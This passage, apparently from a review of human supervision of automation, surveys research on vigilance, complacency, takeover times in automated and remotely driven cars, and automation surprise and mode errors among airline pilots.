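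Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describes Peter Hancock's view that typical laboratory displays cause the vigilance decrement by boring people and taking away their sense of control, which real workplaces need not do. Joel Warm and his colleagues had argued in 1996 that, however good the display is, automation increasingly moves operators from active control to monitoring and so makes a decrement more likely. Military drone missions often involve this kind of monotonous monitoring, so Hancock's objection is somewhat weaker, at least for drones. A safety pilot's situation is less like the laboratory, because the pilot feels the aircraft move and will be hurt if it crashes.

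Findings on partly automated cars are more mixed than the simulator results might suggest. Vasta and Biondi (2025) carried out a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier findings conflicted. Some studies had found that partial automation left drivers with a poor level of mental workload, while others had found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some had recorded many more glances away from the road.

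Sharpe (2025) goes further than most in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, arguing that continuous, perfect vigilance is biologically impossible, even for military personnel and experienced meditators. If so, nobody can fully meet a legal duty to watch at every moment. People may still be able to watch well enough, depending on how often their attention lapses and how long a hazard lasts.

### When checking less makes sense

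People also miss faults because they stop looking for them. Pilots call this complacency, and experiments at Raja Parasuraman's laboratory in Washington made it measurable.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults operate a simple computer flight simulation. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while an automated system monitored four gauges and corrected any pointer that drifted from its normal position. These faults occurred 16 times every ten minutes. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

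For half the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some of them and 9 for the others. For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two levels. On average, the automation missed the same number of faults in both groups. Participants with variable automation soon detected more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection stayed low among those with constant automation. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off without telling the participants. The constant group's detection improved but remained below the other group's.

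Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the effect in two experiments with a total of 40 participants. The groups diverged after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. This suggests that people missed failures because other tasks competed for their attention, not because they were unable to watch. A safety driver whose only task is monitoring may therefore detect failures well, as long as the driver isn't distracted by something else. Investigators of the 2018 Tempe crash found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

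The 1992 experiment suggests that less predictable automation keeps people alert, but this is hard to apply. No one would make a car's controller worse every ten minutes, and Bainbridge had warned that adding artificial failures would make operators lose trust in the system. The experiment also doesn't show that higher reliability by itself makes people complacent, because participants whose automation had constant reliability did about equally badly whether it missed two faults per block or seven. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that the problem would persist at 99% reliability or more, but they didn't test this.

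Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency" in 2000. They argued that an operator with several tasks should check a reliable machine only occasionally, and will therefore miss some faults through bad luck. A researcher must work out how often a sensible person would have checked before calling the operator complacent. The Washington experimenters had told participants to supervise the automation but focus on the joystick and the fuel, so participants who neglected the gauges to some extent were following instructions. This objection doesn't explain the gap between the groups, because both had the same instructions.

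A simple calculation shows why occasional checking can be sensible. Suppose a check costs c in lost attention, faults arise λ times an hour, and an unnoticed fault does damage at a rate of L an hour until somebody sees it. Checking every T hours then costs on average

c/T + λLT/2

per hour, since a fault waits half an interval before the next check. The cheapest interval is T = √(2c/λL). If faults become a hundred times rarer, the operator should check a tenth as often.

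*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a fuller calculation for a flight simulation like Parasuraman's, in which the best checking strategy was the same at every level of reliability. Earlier participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient with time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

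Moray and Inagaki's point holds for a fault that persists until the operator finds it, such as a balloon drifting slowly off station, but it is much less reassuring in a car. A driver who glances up briefly every ten seconds will catch about three in ten hazards that last three seconds each. Those glances may be a reasonable use of attention if hazards are rare enough, but the driver will still have failed in a duty to watch continuously.

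One long experiment suggests that people can manage with part of their attention if the system alerts them when they are needed. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, ran four-hour simulated missions with several unmanned vehicles. Scheduling algorithms handled most of the work but sometimes made poor choices, and the operator had to contribute every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half the time. Their ability to concentrate declined over the session, but they generally reacted faster to system-generated events as it went on.

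The best performer paid attention for most of the session. The second-best was distracted for almost a third of it but scored only 1% lower by switching back to the task at regular intervals. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. Cummings and colleagues concluded that people can manage boredom by switching attention efficiently, though they left open how often to switch. Their result supports rules that let operators look away until the vehicle alerts them. It provides little evidence about hazards that arise without an alert, and an imperfect schedule is a less serious problem than a policy steering towards the verge.

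### Out of the loop

Even an operator who notices a failure may handle it badly after a long time without controlling anything. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It combines the loss of skill that Bainbridge described with a loss of situation awareness, which is the operator's understanding of what is around the vehicle and what will happen next.

Short periods of automation seem to do little harm to later manual performance. In a separate experiment from the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people work manually for ten minutes, with one task automated for ten minutes, and then manually again for ten minutes, repeating this cycle four times. People performed about as well after the automated period as before it, although they later recalled noticing only a quarter to a half of the small irregularities that the experimenters had planted in the automated task. Ten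 minutes is too short for skills to fade, so the experiment can't rule out harm from months of supervision.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments comparing more and less automated versions of a task. A version counted as more automated if it gave the person less say, or if it chose and carried out actions rather than only gathering and analysing information. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

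More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (average correlation 0.51), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34). The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Situation awareness also tended to be lower with more automation (−0.29), though results varied between studies.

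The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments where the more automated version chose actions as well as analysing information, with correlations of 0.68 and −0.90. A policy that steers a car also chooses actions, so the −0.90 looks worrying, but only two of the six experiments measured what people did after a breakdown. The method also ranked results by whether differences were statistically significant, so −0.90 describes how consistent the ordering was, not how much worse people performed.

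Most of the participants were students who had learned the task that day. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used other participants, and that these four show little of the pattern. Only one of the four, which tested air traffic controllers, included an automation failure, and it found no effect.

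Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the prediction with licensed crews, who carried out realistic procedures with different amounts of automation in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Situation awareness rose with more automation, when it was predicted to fall, and neither workload nor performance during failures changed as predicted.

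The lumberjack researchers Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this was the wrong test because the automation, which guided crews through test procedures, never failed. Instead, a plant valve failed to close, and one would expect working automation to help with that. In the awareness test, crews identified which readings mattered rather than reporting what those readings were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have missed a real difference, and the crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the predicted trend.

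Their point about the valve is the most damaging, because someone supervising a learned controller worries mainly that the controller itself will go wrong, and the nuclear experiment didn't examine that. But the reply doesn't show whether experienced professionals suffer as students do when highly automated equipment fails. That question is still largely untested in these experiments, and Jamieson and Skraaning are right that designers shouldn't treat the student results as a forecast for trained crews.

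### Rare dangers and needless interventions

Even an operator who is very good at telling danger from safety and never tires can intervene mostly when there is no danger, because danger is rare. Suppose 1 moment in 10,000 is dangerous, and the operator intervenes in 90% of dangerous moments and 1% of safe ones. In a million moments, the operator would intervene in 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only 90 of these 10,089 interventions, or about 1 in 112, would be necessary.

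In general, if p is the share of moments that are dangerous, h the share of those that the operator catches and f the share of safe moments in which the operator intervenes, the chance that an intervention was necessary is

hp / (hp + f(1 − p)).

If engineers improve the controller until only 1 moment in 100,000 is dangerous, about 1 in 1,112 of the same operator's interventions is necessary. Nearly all the needless interventions happen in safe moments, which are about as common as before.

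If each moment lasts a second, this operator takes over needlessly about every 100 seconds. No passenger would tolerate this, and grabbing the wheel can itself cause an accident. In the lane-keeping car described earlier, a needless intervention would also have cut short an attempt and trained the policy as if it had driven badly. Real operators therefore wait for stronger evidence before they act, so they miss some real dangers.

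Signal detection theory, the standard model for such decisions, lets us estimate how many. It assumes that the operator has an impression of danger at each moment, which is stronger on average when the danger is real, and intervenes whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. With a higher threshold, the operator makes fewer needless interventions but also catches fewer real dangers. The table starts from the operator above, who catches 90% of real dangers and intervenes in 1% of safe moments. Its last two columns show what happens if this operator raises the threshold until half of all interventions are necessary.

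| Dangerous moments | Necessary interventions at the original threshold | Dangers caught at the higher threshold | Dangers missed per million moments at the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 65% | about 350 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 112 | 36% | about 64 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,112 | 14% | about 9 |

As the controller becomes more reliable, the human catches a smaller share of its failures. Even so, fewer dangers get past both of them in the last row than in the first, with almost all the improvement coming from the controller. In the last row, a company that counts on its safety driver to catch 90% of the remaining failures would be badly wrong.

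The same arithmetic applies to automatic warnings. A detector that flags 1% of safe moments would give 111 false warnings for each real one, and drivers would soon learn to ignore it. If rules let operators look away until the vehicle alerts them to step in, the vehicle needs a detector with a false alarm rate far below 1%.

Experiments rarely use signals as rare as 1 in 10,000 events, because researchers would need participants for days. Grier writes that signals typically make up 2 to 5% of events in laboratory work, which is 200 to 500 times that rate. Greenlee's drivers showed their decline in a task with a hazard every minute or so.

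The table also assumes that dangers stay equally easy to recognise as they become rarer, which is probably too optimistic for a learned controller. Developers retrain the controller on the failures testers find, so the remaining failures are likely to be ones nobody has seen, and even an operator who has watched for months may not know what to look for.

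## Experiments on taking back control

To take over a moving vehicle in time, an operator must notice that something is wrong, look at the right part of the scene, understand it, decide what to do, act on the controls and then steady the vehicle. Experimenters usually measure takeover time, which runs from the warning or visible failure to the first effective control action and so excludes steadying the vehicle.

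Most of the experiments used driving simulators. On test tracks, special software or a person in the back seat often simulated the automation. The experiments therefore provide more evidence about people than about how a learned controller fails.

### The time budget

The time budget runs from the first sign of a problem to the last moment at which action can still prevent harm. A takeover succeeds only if all of its steps fit:

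t(notice) + t(look) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(link) ≤ T

Here T is the time budget and t(link) is the data link delay, which is zero for someone on board. People overlap some steps, for example by reaching for the wheel while still looking around, so each term counts only the time its step adds.

The manoeuvre itself has to fit too. Suppose a car at speed v brakes at a steady rate a for a stationary hazard at distance d. It needs v²/2a metres to stop and covers the rest of the distance at its original speed, so

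T = (d − v²/2a) / v.

A car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs about 28.6 metres to stop. If the hazard comes into view 60 metres ahead, the driver has the remaining 31.4 metres, or 1.57 seconds, to react and start braking. A remote driver whose link takes 0.15 seconds each way has only 1.27 seconds, because the view of the hazard and the braking command both arrive late. At 30 m/s the car needs 64 metres to stop, so even a driver who reacted instantly could not stop it in time.

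Researchers often use "time budget" differently, to mean the time until the car would reach the hazard at its present speed, which is 3 seconds in this example. "Lead time" is a clearer name for this, because a driver can't use all of that time to react.

### How long drivers take after a warning

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing dangerous was happening. Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that 26 men and women aged 20 to 52 took part, at a simulated 70 mph, and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. Drivers who had a second task were slower, and their times varied more. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers advised designers to plan for the whole range of times,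 not just the average.

The slowest of these takeovers took far longer than the ten seconds that UN rules normally allow. But these drivers had no reason to hurry, and drivers take over much faster when the situation is urgent.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Each mean covers a group of drivers, so individual times varied more. Conditions that slowed drivers down also made them less consistent (the correlation between mean and standard deviation was 0.82). The averages probably make drivers look somewhat better than they were, because researchers left out participants who never responded.

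Drivers with more lead time took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to take over. Zhang and colleagues think this reflects motivation more than ability, since people with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. Designers therefore can't treat takeover time as a fixed property of people.

Their statistical model predicts 2.15 seconds for a driver who is looking at a fixed screen, hears an alert and faces an urgent hazard. In the example above, that driver would start braking with 17 metres left and hit the hazard at about 46 km/h. A remote driver with the same reactions and the 0.3-second delay would hit it at about 56 km/h.

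*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles to find out how much lead time is enough. Recommendations from the experiments it compares range from 5 to 15 seconds. Researchers have often tested 7 seconds, but some found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the traffic after that long. On average, the recommended lead time exceeded the takeover time by 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time itself. Heavier traffic also slows takeovers. In one simulator experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

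Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer. They hypothesize that more lead time improves the outcome up to a point, after which the outcome slowly gets worse because takeovers become inefficient and drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. They leave this relationship for others to measure. The predicted decline also depends on counting comfort and efficiency as well as safety, so it is a weak argument for giving drivers less time.

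Takeover times were shorter in real cars than in simulators. The review cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, from which Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds. Most of these were presumably by test drivers who were already watching the road, so we can infer little from them about how quickly a driver watching a film would take over.

### Regaining control after the first input

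Liang and colleagues count a takeover as complete when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. They prefer this to timing how quickly the driver's hands reach the wheel, since drivers grab it almost by reflex and about equally fast in very different situations. But even a deliberate input may be a bad one. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, distinguishes between looking at the road, understanding the scene, intending to act and being able to control the car, and notes that these develop at different speeds.

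Drivers who take over quickly often do so poorly. In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers at 120 km/h a lead time of either 5 or 7 seconds. Drivers given 5 seconds took over after 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.9 for those given 7, but handled the situation less well. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a short takeover time can indicate danger, because drivers who are short of time brake and steer harshly.

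Estimates of how long drivers need to steady their steering after taking back control vary widely. In a 2014 simulator experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers took 35 to 40 seconds. In *Automation Aftereffects* (2022), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues report an experiment on public roads in which all the drivers did so within 5 seconds. Part of the difficulty is that researchers don't agree on what to measure. Liang and colleagues found 38 different indicators of a takeover's outcome, and some conflict. For example, a driver who brakes violently scores well for keeping clear of the obstacle ahead but jolts the passengers.

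### Warned takeovers and silent failures

Drivers did well on a test track when the car warned them in good time. In *Automation Aftereffects*, 17 Volvo employees played a game on a dashboard tablet while a person in the back seat secretly steered, posing as the automation. A sound, a tug of the seat belt and a message told them to take over about 9 to 11 seconds before they reached a narrow path between traffic cones. All of them took over well ahead of the cones and nobody crashed. They then drove slightly faster and accelerated slightly harder than in manual driving. The task was fairly easy because they had already driven through the cones twice.

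In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested what happens without a warning. They put 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on driving automation, in a Volvo XC90 on a rural test track near Gothenburg. The car followed another car at up to 70 km/h, with nearly perfect steering and spacing. The participants had to supervise it and could steer or brake at any time, and a backup safety driver sat in the car. After 30 minutes, the car ahead suddenly swerved around either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag in the lane.

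The first experiment gave 30 drivers brief instructions and no reminders to watch the road. The obstacle was always the dummy car, and the test car braked for it by itself. Only six drivers steered, only one of them before the automatic braking began. Eleven of the 30 had looked away or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds during the drive, and one was asleep when the dummy car appeared.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake. Sixteen drivers first read a two-page manual, which explained that the car had limitations and that they were responsible for safety. The other 60 had classroom training about a week earlier, with videos and an explicit warning that the car would not react to certain obstacles. All 76 received reminders if they looked away for too long, and 30 also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at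 it.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used the videos to time these 76 drivers' responses. The obstacle was briefly visible about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the leading car, and reappeared when the test car was about 60 metres or 3 seconds away. This nearly matches the example above, with about 1.7 seconds to begin braking. Of the 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle, most only steered and 6 braked. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. Yet about a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, and about half never began to steer.

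Most of the 21 drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, despite instructions to the contrary. One had been about to steer but thought the car would go round the bag. All 21 reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle. Drivers with high trust began to steer a median of 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust. The drivers rated their trust after the event, though, so the outcome may have influenced their ratings.

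The 28% is a poor estimate of crash rates on public roads. The obstacles were soft, the drivers knew they were in an experiment, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people would. But the result seriously undermines any rule that treats watching the road as proof that a driver is ready to act, because these drivers saw the obstacle and waited for the car to deal with it.

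Drivers may be even more tempted to wait when the controller is learned. The experimenters could tell drivers what the car would ignore because they had arranged it. A learned policy might steer around nine rubbish bags and hit the tenth, and a driver who has seen it avoid nine has good reason to expect it to avoid the next one.

Pipkorn and colleagues distinguish such a declared limitation from a silent failure, in which the system stops working as intended without notice. The distinction is less useful for a learned controller because its manual can't list every limitation.

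Drivers in simulators also act late when they have to spot the danger themselves. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared manual driving with hands-off automation that the driver had to supervise. With the automation on, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and had less time left before a collision. Most drivers in manual control acted ahead of the hazard.

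### Taking over from a distance

A remote driver has to fit the same steps into less time, with poorer information. With a delay of 0.15 seconds each way, a car at 20 m/s is 3 metres ahead of where it appears on the screen. The delay also makes steering harder, because the driver sees the effect of a correction only after the full round trip and may correct again in the meantime, then have to undo the excess.

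In *Teleoperation*, Stefan Neumeier and colleagues (2019) tested 28 people in a driving simulator with different delays. Participants already drove worse at a delay of about 300 milliseconds, the round trip in the example. A delay that kept changing did not consistently make their driving worse, which is mildly encouraging for remote driving over mobile networks. However, one small simulator experiment can't establish a safe limit, since a delay that is harmless while parking may be dangerous on a fast bend.

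With much longer delays, people stop steering continuously. Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell found in 1963 that operators of a remote mechanical arm made a small movement, waited to see the result and then moved again. A remote driver can do this with a vehicle crawling out of a blocked junction, but not with one travelling at 20 m/s.

Cameras can also leave out much of what a driver on board would see. In a 2007 review of research on remotely operated robots, Jessie Chen, Ellen Haas and Michael Barnes concluded that a narrow field of view makes it harder to judge speed and distance and to notice obstacles. More cameras can widen the view, but the remote driver has more images to search within the same time budget.

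Someone at a desk can't feel the vehicle brake or skid either. Lawrence Frank, John Casali and Walter Wierwille (1988) delayed the picture and the motion of a driving simulator separately, and found that a late picture did more harm than late motion. Isabelle Siegler and colleagues (2001) switched a simulator's motion off altogether and found that people braked harder, so remote drivers may brake more sharply than they intend.

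These experiments tested people who were already driving or operating the machine. A remote driver who has been doing something else must first work out where the vehicle is, what surrounds it and why it needs help. Even the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, measured mostly in people sitting at the controls, is more than twice the 1.27 seconds available in the example. Remote driving therefore makes most sense for a vehicle that has already slowed down or stopped by itself.

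### Alerts, driver monitoring and training

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies, which gives a fairly direct estimate of how much each change helps or hurts.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 seconds faster* |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
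| Any takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task | 1.19 seconds slower* |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |

*Five or fewer studies.

An audible alert saves 1.41 seconds, which is nearly the whole time budget in the example. Further refinements seem to add little: alerts that also showed where the danger was did not shorten takeover times, although they might help drivers choose a better response. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing drivers, keeping phones out of their hands when takeovers may be urgent, and building sensors that detect hazards further ahead. Alerts cannot help when a learned policy makes a mistake that the detectors miss.

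In the Volvo experiments, a person watching a video of the driver's face acted as the driver-monitoring system by following fixed rules. In the second experiment, for example, a driver who looked away for 3.4 seconds got a reminder. A median of 7.0% of glances away from the road lasted over 2 seconds in that experiment, compared with 11.3% in the first, and nobody looked away for more than 8 seconds. The reminders may not fully explain the difference, because the drivers had also received fuller instructions. Five of these 16 drivers hit the rubbish bag even though they appeared attentive.

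Monitoring may be more useful for spotting risky drivers early than for checking them at the moment of danger. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of the same drivers in which 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Slow reactions to the reminders were another warning sign. A car could respond to these signs by ending the automated drive before anything goes wrong, but the analysis only examined crashes after they happened. Predicting how quickly a particular driver will respond is also difficult. Liang and colleagues regard steering and pedal sensors as well-tested predictors of takeover time, but camera measures of attention as still emerging.

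Making drivers hold the wheel didn't help in the third Volvo experiment. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who didn't have to, and they did not steer any earlier. Holding the wheel might help with other failures. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment in which a car drifted out of its lane without warning. More drivers caught the drift when those who ignored the car's reminders had to put their hands on the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues also suggest that a driver already holding the wheel might counter a sudden wrong turn by reflex. A policy that steers towards the verge is closer to these cases than to the rubbish bag.

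The results for training are the most mixed. People took back control one second faster the second time they were asked, but the second request usually came in the same session, when they had good reason to expect it. Classroom teaching helped much less in the Volvo experiments. Among drivers who faced the rubbish bag and did not have to hold the wheel, 5 of 16 crashed after reading the manual and 4 of 15 after the classroom training. These groups are too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but the results do not support relying on a lesson given a week earlier.

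Having operators practise takeovers looks more promising than telling them about takeovers. Airlines and carmakers can rehearse known faults, but people training operators to supervise a learned controller would first have to find out which of its mistakes to rehearse, and might have to start again after each update.

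## Simulator studies and surveys of automation surprise

To prepare operators for a controller's mistakes, trainers need to know what surprises them. Aviation researchers have collected examples since the 1980s, when airliners gained computers that could fly most of a route.

Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, studied Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines for three years. Most were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors. According to Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, about 55% of the pilots with more than a year on the 757 agreed that its automation still surprised them. Wiener summed up the problem in three questions that pilots often asked about the automation: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do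 next?

In 1997 Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings used the term "automation surprise" for cases where the automation does something its crew didn't expect, or fails to do something they did. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate command, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives them little feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The software behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, moved the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

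Woods and Sarter also found that crews rarely discover the misunderstanding from their displays. They usually discover it when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying level past the point where it should have begun to descend. By then they may have used up much of their time budget.

### How a mode error happens

A mode error occurs when a person gives a command that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner on which pilots set either an angle of descent or a vertical speed using the same display, where the two kinds of target looked almost alike.

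Suppose a pilot on the approach wants to descend at an angle of 2.5 degrees but hasn't noticed that the display is in vertical-speed mode. The pilot dials in a 2 and a 5, which sets the autopilot to descend at 2,500 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses only about 620 feet per minute, so the aircraft descends four times as fast as the pilot intended. From 2,500 feet it would reach the ground in one minute instead of four. The pilot has made no arithmetic error and the autopilot is working correctly, and the only clue on the panel is a small mode label.

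More advanced automation can also change mode without the pilot choosing a new one. Sarter and Woods give the 1990 crash at Bangalore as an example. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, which at that point also activated a mode called "open descent". This mode reduced the engines to idle and did not apply the altitude limits programmed for the approach. The aircraft kept up its speed by descending steeply. The crew discovered what had happened 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

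### What pilots knew about their own aircraft

Sarter and Woods asked 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe times when they were surprised by the flight management system, the computer that follows a programmed route, speed and altitude. They received 135 replies, from pilots who had flown the type for an average of 944 hours.

The most common problems involved vertical navigation, in which the computer calculates a descent path and follows it. In 25 reports, pilots said they couldn't picture the path the computer had calculated, so they couldn't tell what it would do to stay on it. In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000. The pilots complied but left the old cruise altitude in the computer. When it was time to descend, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out why. Once they started the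 descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the path, and the aircraft reached its maximum permitted speed.

Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that pilots hadn't commanded. For example, the computer might abandon a selected rate of climb because the aircraft was getting too slow. This protects the aircraft, but it can change the rate of climb or descent dramatically while the crew is busy with something else.

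A survey can only find problems that pilots know about, so Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots in a simulator on a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 on scheduled flights, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with any of the main routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but unusual situations were much harder.

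Before take-off, for example, the experimenters asked the pilots how they would abort the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the autothrottle pushes the engines towards take-off thrust, so a pilot who pulls the levers back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or the levers will advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step, though three of them remembered it when prompted. Of the four who included it, one did so only because he thought it was standard procedure. The pilots described the abort rather than performing it, and some might have held the levers back by hand in a real emergency.

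The pilots were asked how to leave the automatic approach mode after it had locked on to the runway's guidance signals. Only three knew all three ways, and seven knew none. A pilot might need to leave the mode immediately to avoid another aircraft. The experimenters also made the descent guidance signal disappear, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display that had shown it.

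Experience helped with some of the problems. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once and then forgot to activate a mode that would follow it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But one participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this," and ordinary flights rarely expose gaps in what pilots know about emergencies.

### Looking without understanding

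Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes Boeing research in which pilots missed 30 to 40% of changes on the mode display, even though a green box briefly highlights each one. Reminders to look at the display might help if pilots miss changes because they aren't looking at it. In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator to find out where they were looking.

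*What's it doing now* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment in which ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles, using their real checklists and procedures. The experimenters changed clearances along the way and sometimes made the mode display show a false mode. Pilots checked basic information such as speed and altitude much more than the state of the automation. They often failed to verify modes they had selected themselves.

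In one test, the aircraft was cruising in a vertical navigation mode that would keep it level at its planned descent point. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that only four of the 20 pilots corrected the mode in time. Nine looked at the mode but did nothing, and the remaining seven apparently never looked at it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and didn't understand why.

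So reminders to look could have helped at most seven of the 16 pilots who missed the problem. The other nine either didn't take in what they saw or didn't know what it meant for the descent. These nine would have passed an eye-tracking check, as would the Volvo drivers who watched a rubbish bag until they hit it.

Pilots may also be thinking about something other than the flight. Flight Safety Foundation describes an experiment in which Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler asked 18 pilots what they were thinking about while they flew a simulated arrival into New York. Mumaw and Billman report that pilots' minds sometimes wandered, but that they seemed able to suppress this when they expected a short, important period of monitoring. That ability is useful before a planned descent but helps less with a controller whose difficult moments come without notice.

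### How often surprises happen on ordinary flights

Simulator experiments present many awkward events in an hour, so they can't show how often surprises occur in normal work. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, asked 200 Dutch airline pilots how often they were surprised. The pilots experienced about three surprises a year each. Fewer than 10% of the surprises they described put the aircraft into an undesired state, meaning an unintended position, speed or configuration. De Boer and Hurts estimated that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years.

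The typical pilot in the survey made 28 flights a month. At that rate, a surprise occurs on about one flight in 110, and a reportable one on between one in 340 and one in 1,000. These rates are low for any one pilot, but an airline operating 1,000 flights a day would have about nine surprises daily. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

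*Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) uses the same survey to compare two explanations. One is that pilots trust the automation too much and so stop checking it. The other is that they are constantly trying to make sense of a complicated system, and are surprised when what they see no longer fits their understanding of it. The answers seem to favour the second. Only 12% of pilots named excessive trust or complacency as a cause of their latest surprise, and 59% said the event hadn't changed their trust. Pilots noticed the problem themselves in 89% of cases, while an alerting system detected it in only 7%.

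This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people may not recognise their own complacency, and pilots asked to recall a surprise will probably choose one they noticed. Pilots also blamed a system malfunction in 63% of cases. *Models of Automation Surprise* treats this answer as a sign that they had misunderstood the system, because aircraft systems are so reliable. That may often be right, but the survey didn't check any of the aircraft for malfunctions.

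The figures on trust are still worrying. At least a fifth of the pilots must have blamed a malfunction but reported no loss of trust, since 63% and 59% add up to 122%. If that is typical, operators won't necessarily watch the automation more closely after a surprise.

### Startle, surprise and training for both

An operator's reaction to an unexpected event can make the situation worse. Investigators have discussed this in connection with the loss of Air France flight 447 and other accidents. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes startle from surprise, which people often confuse. Startle is a physical response to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what is happening, and it can develop slowly and quietly.

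In their model, a person interprets events through a "frame", a set of connected knowledge and procedures that suits the situation they think they are in. When new information doesn't fit, they have to find a better frame before they can choose the right procedure. This takes mental effort, and the stress of being startled makes it harder. A pilot may know a procedure well and still not use it because their current frame doesn't include it.

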